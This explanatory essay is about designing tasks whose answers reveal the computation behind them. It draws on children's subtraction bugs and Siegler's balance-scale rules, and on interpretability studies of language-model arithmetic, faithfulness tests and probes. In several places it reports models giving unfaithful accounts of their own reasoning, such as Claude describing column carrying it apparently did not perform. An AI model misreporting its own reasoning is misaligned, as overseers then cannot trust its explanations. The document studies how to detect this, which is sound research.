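# Designing tasks whose answers reveal the computation that produced them

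## Why the route behind an answer has to be known

A large language model can write an explanation of how it reached an answer, and people use such explanations to decide how far to trust the model. But an explanation can be false even when the answer is right. To check one, a researcher needs independent knowledge of how the model reached its answer, which nobody has for most models and most questions. Some researchers therefore choose tasks on which different ways of computing the answer give different results, or build models whose inner workings they have fixed in advance.

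One person adds 36 and 59 by writing the numbers in columns, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Another counts up 36 steps from 59. A third has seen the sum often enough to recall the total. All three say 95, so the answer alone doesn't show which method each person used. Similarly, a model's answer doesn't show its *route*, the sequence of internal computations that leads from the input to the answer. *Rival routes* are different routes that could each plausibly produce answers to the same task.

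Psychologists have long faced the problem that people can reach the same answer by different routes. For 5 + 7, *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (Cragg, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) lists retrieving the answer from memory, splitting the sum into 5 + 5 and 10 + 2, and counting on seven from 5. Solution times can mislead too. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) reviews a theory, accepted for some fifteen years, that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number. If they do, solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and average times did. But those averages combined five methods, and the children reported using this one on only 36% of trials. On those trials the theory accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, while on the rest it never accounted for as much as 40%.

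So the children's reports were good but imperfect evidence. In a later experiment, some children said they had counted from one when the experimenters had heard them start from the larger number.

### How a transformer gets to 95

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, word fragments, digits, symbols) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. A stack of layers then updates these lists, one layer after another. The running list at a position is called the *residual stream*. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

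Each layer has two kinds of component that read from the residual stream and add their results to it. *Attention heads* move information between positions. Given "36+59=", for example, a head can bring information about both numbers to the equals sign. *MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks* work within one position. They can turn "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

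A *chain of thought* is the series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. For example, if John has 5 apples and gives 2 to Jane, a model asked how many he has left may write "John starts with 5 apples. 5 − 2 = 3" before answering "3". Each token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so a chain of thought can be part of the route to the answer as well as a description of it. It is neither if the later computation doesn't use the text and the text misdescribes the computation.

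*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path worked with rough sizes and put the sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determined that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) starts from two other possibilities, a memorised addition table and the longhand method taught in school. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the longhand method, writing that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

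The tracing method studies a simplified stand-in for the network, and Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method could have missed a column-addition path, though that isn't likely. But the same explanation could be true of a different network. In *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), small transformers of one to three layers, trained on addition, do implement the carrying method, so "I carried the 1" would describe them well. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the sum, the answer or the wording of the explanation.

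### Faithful and plausible explanations

Claude's account of its arithmetic is *plausible*, which *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines as coherent with human reasoning and understanding. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes the route the model used. A reader who knows arithmetic can judge whether Claude's account is plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on the network.

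*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a hypothetical example of explanations that help users but have nothing to do with how the model decided. A system explains a model's decisions by highlighting text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions.

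Asking people to grade explanations does not solve this. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanation would not need the explanation. An answer key does not help either, because it gives the correct method, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to describe the mistake. Researchers still use human labels because they have no alternative. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) scores automatic detectors against them throughout, after finding that the benchmark's documentation and released data disagreed about what the label codes meant. Such labels have some value, since an annotator can spot a chain of thought whose steps do not lead to its conclusion, but an annotator who reads "carried the 1" cannot tell whether the model did so.

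Two models can give the same answers through different reasoning, just as a person who adds column by column and a person who counts will agree on every sum if neither makes a mistake. This refutes the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the field's work relies on this assumption, though they do not endorse it themselves.

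Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, so they want faithfulness judged by degree. "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" would leave out most of what happened inside Claude, but it would be much closer to the real computation than the explanation about carrying. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires more than accuracy. It counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if, among other things, changing that state would change the report. A network that wrote "I carried the 1" after every sum would fail this requirement even when the report was correct.

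### What tests on outputs measure

Most tests of faithfulness rely on a model's inputs and outputs. In one, a researcher inserts a word into the question and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation never mentions the word. In another, the researcher suggests a wrong answer in the prompt and checks whether the explanation mentions the suggestion's influence. Another common test is to add a mistake to the chain of thought and check whether the final answer follows from it.

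Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they can establish only whether those outputs fit together. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the internal process behind the answer, which the tests never examine. Parcalabescu and Frank hold that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since the pathways that produce answers and explanations may not share parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

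Suppose a model's explanation of an addition mentions a carry when, and only when, the last digits add up to 10 or more. Changing 36 + 59 to 30 + 59 then changes the answer from 95 to 89 and removes the carry from the explanation. The explanation fits the answer in both cases, whichever route the model used, so a test of this consistency would pass both Claude and the small transformers that carry.

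Such a test can still catch a contradiction. If a suggested answer changes the model's choice and the explanation gives other reasons, the explanation has left out something that influenced the result. A pass is only provisional, because the next edit may reveal an inconsistency. A fail can also be misread. A model that ignores a mistake planted in its chain of thought may be able to answer from the question alone, in which case the result shows that the chain of thought was unnecessary, but not that it was false.

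The tests also give conflicting results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on the same models and data, with 100 samples per task. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. Part of that spread comes from mixing explanations written before the answer with explanations written after it, but the results for chains of thought alone still range from 1% to 58%. The older model GPT-2 scored 100% on two of those tests and 0% on the other three. It hardly ever changed its answer, whatever the edit, which some tests count as a pass and others as a failure. Without ground truth, we can't tell which test, if any, is right.

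*Ground truth* here means the route that researchers know a model uses, by construction or by test, so that they can score explanations against it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created ground truth to score tests of whether explanations are faithful. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false fact that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer "No", but for different and known reasons, so an explanation that is true of one copy is false of the other. A good test should give the true explanation the higher score, and choosing at random would score 0.50. Across two models and four tasks, none of the seven tests beat 0.50 by a statistically significant margin in all eight combinations of model and task. The most reliable test, which rewords the chain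 of thought and checks that the answer stays the same, scored above 0.50 in all eight but never above 0.61, and the margin was significant in only five.

These results depend on whether the model adopted the false facts. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied them through the prompt. On one task, which used city-country analogies, the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation in fewer than half of the pairs. Incorrect labels may account for some of the poor scores on that task. The study still undermines any claim that the outside tests had already been shown to work.

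### Circuits, probes and interventions

The obvious way to find the route behind an answer is to look inside the network. A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a computation, such as the attention heads and MLP blocks that add two digits and pass on the carry in a small transformer.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes look for numerical quantities at the equals sign of three-digit sums. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) used a probe to look for remainders of the sum, such as its last digit, and found that better internal access to numerical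 information did not stop accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers.

In an *intervention*, researchers change a written step or an internal value and check whether the answer changes. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model had used the state as an intermediate step.

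Interventions on a value inside a model often fail even when probes can read that value. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo-3-7B and found that probes could read the carry. Dalton then took 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries and swapped the part of the activations that seemed to hold the carry. This produced the complete predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at an early checkpoint and 12.5% in the final model. A cruder swap of whole activations never worked. Dalton notes that the intervention may have failed because of where and how it was made, so the result does not prove that the model didn't use the carry.

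A successful intervention can also mislead. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, an intervention on a Llama model seemed to locate the carry, but in the chosen problems the carry always went together with the tens digit of the answer. The effect disappeared on random problems that separated the two.

Finding the same internal concepts behind an explanation and an answer is even weaker evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, 2026) measured how much the concepts active after a chain of thought overlapped with those active in a direct answer, then removed the shared concepts to see how much the answer depended on them. High overlap raised the chance of a large effect by only 8% over the baseline.

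### Three sources of ground truth

Sometimes the answer alone is enough to tell two routes apart. On 36 + 59, a route that drops the carry gives 85 and full column addition gives 95. The sum is therefore a *diagnostic item* for these routes, meaning an input on which they give different answers. Finding such inputs takes some method. A diagnostic item can rule out every listed route that would have given a different answer, but a route that nobody listed might have produced the same one.

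Researchers can also build a network to follow a route they choose. Lindner and colleagues' Tracr compiles a readable program into a transformer's weights, and others train a chosen decision rule into a language model. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work reporting that fine-tuned models can say how much weight they give to different attributes in a decision. These methods give the experimenter a known route, though a trained model must be checked to confirm that it follows the rule, but they cannot show that ordinary models reach their answers the same way.

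Interventions on ordinary models can show that a particular value or written step affects the answer as a proposed route predicts, but not that this route is the only one that fits. There are proofs that several explanations can fit the same network.

Once researchers have ground truth from any of these sources, they can grade a detector of unfaithful explanations. A common score is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful explanation a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one. A detector that ranks 80 of every 100 such pairs correctly has an AUROC of 0.8. Random guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1.0, and a score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the pairs backwards.

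## Listing rival procedures and choosing inputs that separate them

To build a diagnostic item, a researcher has to write down each rival procedure precisely enough to run it and work out in advance what answer it would give. In three-digit subtraction, for example, the correct school procedure works from right to left. If the top digit in a column is too small, the child borrows, adding ten to that digit and taking one from the next column. A child who never borrows may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Another child may add the ten but forget to reduce the next column. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list both mistakes among the subtraction errors they had observed in children.

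The next step is to run all three procedures on some candidate items and compare the answers.

| Item | Correct borrowing | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing the next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 578 − 143 | 435 | 435 | 435 |
| 583 − 148 | 435 | 445 | 445 |
| 523 − 148 | 375 | 425 | 485 |

The problem 578 − 143 needs no borrowing, so all three procedures give 435. A child who borrows wrongly would get 583 − 148 wrong, but the answer wouldn't show which mistake the child made. Of the three problems, only 523 − 148 gives a different answer for each procedure, so it is the item to keep.

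Such predictions are easy to get wrong by hand. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, report that people predicting the symptoms of an error often consider only the steps that one sample problem needs, so they miss the symptoms that appear when another part of the procedure uses the same faulty step. A computer can avoid this mistake by running the whole faulty procedure on every candidate item.

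The researcher also needs to estimate how often people slip. A child who knows how to subtract may still write 7 − 3 = 5, which VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, gives as an example of a careless error rather than a mistaken method. Items like 578 − 143 are useful for this estimate because every procedure on the list gives 435, so any other answer is either a slip or the result of an unlisted procedure. Establishing a low slip rate takes many such items. After 20 correct answers in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the slip rate is still nearly 14%, and it takes 59 to bring that limit below 5%. These items also require no borrowing, so they probably underestimate the slip rate on harder items that do.

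The last decision is how many items to use. Every pair of rivals must give different answers on at least one item. For these three, 523 − 148 alone is enough, but the reason to use more is that a solver may slip on one.

### How much one answer counts

Suppose a child answers 425. Suppose also that children give the answer their procedure produces 95% of the time, and that the other 5% of their answers fall evenly on the 999 other numbers from 0 to 999. A child who takes the smaller digit from the larger then answers 425 with probability 0.95. A child who borrows correctly answers 425 only through a slip, with probability 0.05/999. The ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio, is

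0.95 ÷ (0.05/999) ≈ 19,000.

The answer 425 is therefore about 19,000 times as likely from the first child as from the second.

Real slips aren't spread evenly across the wrong answers. Hardly anyone will write 902, for example. Forgetting to reduce just one column gives 385 or 475. Misremembering one subtraction fact usually changes one digit, and only 27 wrong answers differ from 375 in a single digit. Since 425 differs in two digits, a single misremembered fact will not normally produce it. If all slips were of this kind, the true ratio would be higher than 19,000.

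The more worrying case is a child who can borrow but, when tired or hurried, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column of a problem. This error is easy to make, which is presumably why it is common. With a 5% slip rate, if one slip in ten takes this form, a correct borrower answers 425 with probability 0.005 and the ratio drops to 190. If half of the slips do, the ratio is 38. If all of them do, it is 19, the lowest it can go at that slip rate.

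The probability that a child has the faulty procedure also depends on how common the procedure is, so the ratio alone does not give it. In a class where one child in 100 takes the smaller digit from the larger and the rest borrow correctly, a ratio of 19,000 makes the odds about 190 to 1 that a child who answers 425 has the faulty procedure. A ratio of 190 makes them only about 2 to 1. A second item with a ratio of 190, also answered with the answer the faulty procedure produces, would raise the odds to about 365 to 1, and a third to about 69,000 to 1. Multiplying the ratios assumes that slips on different items are independent. A tired child may make the same slip on all three, and then the second and third items add much less evidence.

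Brown and VanLehn accept an error pattern as real only if one procedure generates all the answers on a test, which makes a coincidental match very unlikely. This rule would be too strict for diagnosing individual children. With a 5% chance of a slip on each item, a child who follows a faulty procedure throughout a 20-item test has only a 36% chance of matching it on every item.

### Children's errors as faulty programs

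The method grew out of research in the 1970s on computer tutors. Brown and Burton set it out in a 1978 paper, "Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills", borrowing the word "bug" from programming. As VanLehn describes it, the researcher models a bug by making one or more small changes, such as deleting a rule, to a formal version of the correct procedure. If a child has that bug and makes no slips, the altered procedure reproduces the child's answers digit for digit.

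A 1977 report by Brown and colleagues describes a boy who, whenever a column came to ten or more, wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit. Given a word problem that called for 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1. 7 + 2 is 9. 9 + 8 is 17, so he wrote 1, and 2 + 1 is 3. His teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems. For much of the school year the teacher had also thought his arithmetic was random, and at first the researchers did too. He followed the same procedure in multiplication, where he got 24 for 68 × 46. Finding the same bug in a second operation is better evidence for it than another page of sums would have been.

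To find such bugs automatically, Brown and colleagues broke addition and subtraction into small subprocedures, such as finding a column's difference or taking one from the next column. They gave each subprocedure two or three faulty versions on average. The computer replaces a subprocedure with a faulty version, runs the whole procedure on the problems the child has done, and keeps the faulty versions that reproduce the child's answers. It also tries combinations, since a child may both carry wrongly and believe that 8 + 7 is 17. Trying all the single and multiple bugs took about two seconds of computer time. Burton's later program, Debuggy, helped to analyse the work of thousands of students. VanLehn counts 76 kinds of subtraction bug in that work.

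### Siegler's balance scale

In 1976 Siegler used a similar idea on a task with only three possible answers. A child looks at a beam with weights on pegs at each side and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. *The Effect of Feedback and Operational Experience on Children's Rule Learning* describes Siegler's four rules. With Rule I, the child compares the weights and ignores their distance from the centre. With Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only if the weights are equal. With Rule III, the child always considers both, but doesn't know what to do when one side has more weight and the other more distance. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, describe the child as guessing in this case. With Rule IV, the child multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the products, which gives the correct answer.

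*Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)* describes the six types of problem that researchers typically use. In three of them, weight and distance never favor opposite sides. In the other three they do, and each type is named for its outcome. The heavier side goes down in a conflict-weight problem, the side with the greater distance goes down in a conflict-distance problem, and the beam balances in a conflict-balance problem. The percentages below are the share of correct answers each rule predicts, counting a guess among three answers as 33%.

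| Problem type | Example (left; right) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 weights at distance 2; 3 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4 at 2; 2 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 at 3; 3 at 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 4 at 2; 2 at 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 2; 2 at 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance | 3 at 2; 2 at 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

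On conflict-weight problems, children who use Rule III should do worse than younger children who use Rule I, although they understand more about the scale. The younger children ignore distance and are right by luck. A total score would hide this pattern. With equal numbers of each problem type, Rules II and III both average 67%, but a researcher can tell them apart by scoring conflict-weight problems separately.

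Separating Rule II from guessing takes several conflict-weight problems. A child using Rule II always gets such a problem right and a guesser does so a third of the time, so one correct answer favours Rule II by only 3 to 1, even before allowing for slips. Five correct answers in a row favour it by 243 to 1. A single subtraction item gives much stronger evidence because a child can give so many different answers.

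### Children who change procedure

So far the method assumes that a child uses one procedure throughout a test, but VanLehn found that many children don't. Their bugs could appear and disappear over short periods without any teaching in between, sometimes halfway through a test. In one of his studies, 49% of third graders had a stable subtraction bug, compared with 27% of fourth graders and 13% of fifth graders.

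VanLehn attributes the decline to more of the older children knowing the correct procedure, and the share who were free of bugs did rise, from 19% to 39% to 60%. But that can't be the whole explanation, because among the rest, the share with a stable bug also fell. It went from 60% to 44% to about a third, so most of the fifth graders who still had trouble had no stable bug to diagnose.

Brown and VanLehn, who recall first reacting to such data with "shock and disbelief", argue that the switching is itself systematic. All the textbooks in VanLehn's sample introduced borrowing with two-column problems, such as 65 − 19, where the next column is also the leftmost. A child can't tell from these problems whether the rule is to borrow from the next column or from the leftmost, because both rules give the same answer, 46 in this case. On 365 − 109, the first rule gives 256 and the second gives 166.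 VanLehn proposes that a child taught this way looks for a column that is both next and leftmost, gets stuck when a longer problem has none, and improvises. One child improvised in three ways on a single test, borrowing without reducing any column on three problems, borrowing correctly on two and borrowing from the leftmost column on seven.

On this account the child has a stable procedure with a gap in it, and fills the gap differently from one problem to the next. VanLehn says that the theory predicted such switching before any evidence of it existed, which slightly overstates the case, since *Repair Theory* already mentions anecdotal evidence. The account predicts that a child will switch only among different ways of filling the same gap. It is also consistent with the children who kept one bug when retested two days later, or in some cases after six months.

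A test designer can allow for switching between procedures by spreading several items of the same type through the test, and by listing an incomplete procedure with every way around its gap. Averaging the answers would hide the switching, just as average solution times hid the mix of methods in Siegler's study of addition. The same caution applies to language models that mix routes.

### Whether children follow rules at all

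A different objection to Siegler's rules was that a child might have no rule and instead combine weight and distance into one rough impression, giving each more or less importance. Researchers who score every answer sheet against four rules could then see rules where there are none. They can check for this with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts children into groups with similar patterns of answers. They then compare how well groups defined by rules and a model without rules fit the data.

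*The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) made this comparison on two datasets. The rule-based model fitted best for 779 people who took a standard paper test, while a hybrid of rules and weighted impressions fitted best for 808 who played an online version with feedback, time pressure and rewards. The reanalysis supports Siegler for the kind of test he used, but it doesn't show that children follow rules whenever they think about balance. Because the two versions differed in several ways, we can't tell which difference mattered.

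Other reanalyses find rules, but not always Siegler's. In *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding*, 21% of children fell into a group that seemed to add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. Another 36% fell into two groups that matched none of the proposed strategies. The same problem arises in subtraction, where *The Trouble With Error Patterns* reports that programs which diagnose children from their answers alone fail with about half of them.

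### Rivals missing from the list

Even if a solver makes no mistakes, an answer identifies the procedure the solver used only if that procedure is on the list and no other listed procedure gives the same answer. The answer cannot show that the list is complete.

A child might solve 523 − 148 by adding ten in the ones column without reducing the tens, then taking the smaller digit from the larger in the tens column. The ones digit is 13 − 8 = 5, the tens digit is 4 − 2 = 2 and the hundreds digit is 5 − 1 = 4, which gives 425. A researcher with the original list of three procedures would conclude, at 19,000 to 1, that this child never borrows. But that ratio compares always taking the smaller digit from the larger with correct borrowing. The ratio between always taking the smaller digit from the larger and the child's actual procedure, which isn't on the list, is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, so the answer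 favours neither. This combination of errors is plausible because each appears separately in Brown and VanLehn's catalogue, and they report that children quite commonly have two bugs at once.

The two procedures agree on this item because 13 − 8 and 8 − 3 are both 5, so adding more items with the same coincidence in the ones column would not separate them. Changing one digit to make the problem 524 − 148 does separate them, because a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger answers 424, while a child with the combined error answers 426.

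A correct answer can mislead in the same way. Some children borrow properly except from a zero, which they leave unchanged. They correctly answer 375 to 523 − 148, but on 503 − 148 they answer 365 instead of 355. Sometimes an answer does show that a procedure is missing from the list. If a child answers 400, none of the three listed procedures fits, so the researcher can look for another. In this case it is a bug in which the child writes 0 in any column that needs borrowing.

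The same thing happened to a team of teachers playing Buggy, Brown and colleagues' game for training people in diagnosis. The computer played a pupil with a hidden bug and gave 17 + 5 = 13. The teachers tried some similar sums and decided that the pupil was adding the carry back into the column it came from. On this theory, 7 + 5 makes 12, the carried 1 is added to the 2 to make 3, and the 1 in the tens column stays. When the game tested them on 21 + 39, their theory predicted 51, but the pupil's answer was 15. The teachers then tried 51 + 1707 and got 21. All three answers fit a pupil who ignores the columns and adds up all the digits. Brown and colleagues point out that the team's early problems were too much like the first example, which is a poor way to search for other symptoms.

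The list of rival procedures for the balance scale left out addition. A child who adds weight to distance gets all six examples in the table right, just like a child who multiplies them. A better item has four weights at distance 1 on the left and two at distance 3 on the right. A child who compares only the weights predicts that the left side goes down. A child who adds gets 5 on each side and predicts balance. A child who multiplies gets 4 on the left and 6 on the right, and predicts that the right side goes down.

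Missing rules are a particular problem for Rule III, because a group of children following several unlisted rules can look as though they are guessing. *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* (Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues, 1989) examined the criticism that Siegler's method overlooks other rules. Asking people to explain their predictions can reveal such rules. Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well had 22 university students explain each prediction while they worked out how the scale behaves. Before they found the correct rule, the students used rough estimates of distance, numerical rules that worked only for some problems, and comparisons with particular problems. Such explanations may be wrong, but they can still suggest a rival procedure to run on the next set of items.

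Researchers can also generate rival procedures by deleting steps from the correct one and working out how a child might get past each gap. Brown and VanLehn did this for subtraction and produced about a quarter of the bugs in their database. They raised this to about half with an extension that they had tuned to the data and called ad hoc. Researchers therefore had to build the catalogue largely by looking at children's work, even though they had studied subtraction for decades. The catalogue may not include the errors that language models make.

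## Reading a language model's arithmetic errors

The sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833. A language model that gets this sum wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, even though 831 and 834 are much closer. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, use this example to distinguish two ways a model might add. If it adds the numbers as whole quantities, with a little noise, its errors should cluster around 833. If it handles the digits separately, it can get the hundreds digit wrong and the rest right, as in 633. An *error signature* is a pattern of wrong answers that one method produces and others do not.

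Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals of up to 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors fell in a single digit. That figure alone is weak evidence that the model handles digits separately, because a model that added whole quantities and always missed by one would get only the units digit wrong 90% of the time. But the wrong digit was often not the units digit, which is evidence against such a model.

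A second task supports the same conclusion. The model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It chose wrongly in 6% of pairs when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. A model that compared overall sizes should have made the fewest errors when the hundreds digit differed.

The answer 823 still fits several routes. The units column adds up to 23, so carrying 1 instead of 2 gives 823. Reading 238 as 228 also gives 823, as does miscounting the tens column by one. A route like Claude's, which combines a rough total with an exact last digit, gives 823 too if the rough total is ten too low. The answer 633 fits fewer routes. The tens column carries only 1, so losing that carry gives 733, whereas reading 238 as 38 gives 633. Levy and Geva write that the model seems to misread a digit of the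 input, and 633 fits that better than a lost carry. The errors are strong evidence against noisy addition of whole quantities, but they don't show which of the other routes the model uses.

### Looking for the digits inside the model

Levy and Geva then trained probes to read numbers from the model's activations. They designed the probes on the assumption that the model arranges the ten digits evenly around a circle, with the digit *t* at (cos 2π*t*/10, sin 2π*t*/10). They used 1,800 numbers for training and 200 others for testing. The probes read every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for other bases mostly stayed below 20%, and probes that read the whole number as a single value were right less than 1% of the time.

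Llama 3 has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, while Mistral splits numbers into single digits. The digit structure in Llama therefore can't simply come from tokenization. But the probes decoded a number the model had just been given, so their success doesn't show how the model adds.

Levy and Geva tested more directly whether the model uses its digit representations. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were close, for example with the right digit changed but off by one. Swapping in a random number would hit the target 0.1% of the time, so the digits on the circle affect the answer. Levy and Geva acknowledge that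 the many misses could mean the model also represents the number in other ways. Adding zero involves no carrying, so the experiment can't show whether the model carries.

Even a clear pattern of errors may reflect only the last stage of a computation. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* studied three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. Probes predicted the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90% accuracy. A probe that only read the model's own answer would be right about half the time, so the model must often have held information about the correct digit while writing a wrong one.

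Other probes could read the digits of the two input numbers at an early layer, but the sum became readable only much later, which suggests that the probes for the sum were not doing the addition themselves. The researchers conclude that the model holds partial, noisy information about the result and sometimes fails to turn it into the right output. When that happens, the wrong digit may reflect how the model chose its output rather than how it added.

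### Errors at the boundaries of tokens

Longer numbers take up more than one token, and this creates errors that have no counterpart in children's work. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 splits a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 becomes 352, 945 and 6. Their sum, 11831536, has one more digit than either number and is split into 118, 315 and 36. The sum's fourth digit, 3, is the first digit of the second output token, but it comes from adding the 0 and 2 at the end of the inputs' first tokens to a 1 carried from their second tokens.

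In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) gave GPT-3.5 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. On 400 problems where the answer was longer than both inputs, the model was right only 8.25% of the time. In every wrong answer of the correct length, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The size of the error in the fourth digit varied widely, though errors of one were slightly more common.

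Writing the same numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, makes the model group digits from the right, and the pattern disappears. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places helped about as much, so the effect doesn't depend on the familiar look of commas. Separators that kept the left-to-right groups did not help, so extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement. In the problems where Singh and Strouse could check, accuracy did not fall as the number of carries rose. Since the sums themselves stayed the same, the cause is the grouping of the digits.

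Misaligned groups can't fully explain the errors, however. Left-to-right grouping also misaligns a seven-digit number with a nine-digit number, yet the model made only 56 errors in 900 problems where the answer was as long as at least one input. Two-thirds of those 900 problems paired numbers of different lengths. It seems to be enough for one input to line up with the answer.

Nearly all of the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of an output token. A carry from the next token would be added to that digit, so the likely cause is a carry lost or invented between tokens. Singh and Strouse take the regularity of the errors as a sign that the model follows some systematic procedure, rather than matching each sum loosely to similar ones from its training. That is reasonable, but the errors only show where the procedure fails, not what it does inside a three-digit group. A list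 of rival procedures for a language model has to include the ways its tokenizer can divide the numbers, so the list will differ between models. It will also change over time, since GPT-4 lost less accuracy than GPT-3.5 when the digits were grouped from the left.

### How accuracy falls with length

Researchers can also study how often errors occur as a task gets longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that a model's attention is always slightly off. At each step of a long sum, the model should attend to two digits and a carry, but it also attends slightly to irrelevant tokens. These small errors build up over the length of the input, and the model writes a wrong token once their combined size crosses a threshold.

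Their formula gives the accuracy *a* for a task of length *c*, such as a sum of two *c*-digit numbers:

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) ÷ Γ(*q*/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. Their ratio is the probability that the sum of *q* squared random errors stays below the threshold. *r* is a noise rate per token, and *q* is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, for instance towards a few competing digits. Both depend on the model and the prompt.

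When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to *a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). The table compares this formula, using an invented noise rate of 0.001, with a model that has an independent 0.43% chance of error on each digit.

| Digits | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 20 | 92% | 92% |
| 40 | 46% | 84% |
| 60 | 24% | 77% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays almost perfect up to a certain length and then falls quickly, whereas independent errors lower it gradually from the start. Raju and Netrapalli report that the curve for independent errors fits their data poorly.

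Tests of the formula used about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. The eight tasks were reversing lists, applying a chain of linear transformations, a dynamic programming problem, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, plain addition, addition by a prescribed algorithm, binary addition and multiplication. The formula fitted well in most cases. On plain addition, it fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

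The formula assumes that a model works the same way at every length. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that Pro breaks this assumption by using different algorithms for different lengths, much as some children switch procedures partway through a subtraction test. To check, they wrote a prompt that told the model to turn each number into a list of digits and process the lists step by step. They left out the word "addition" to avoid triggering any method the model had already learned. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the curve.

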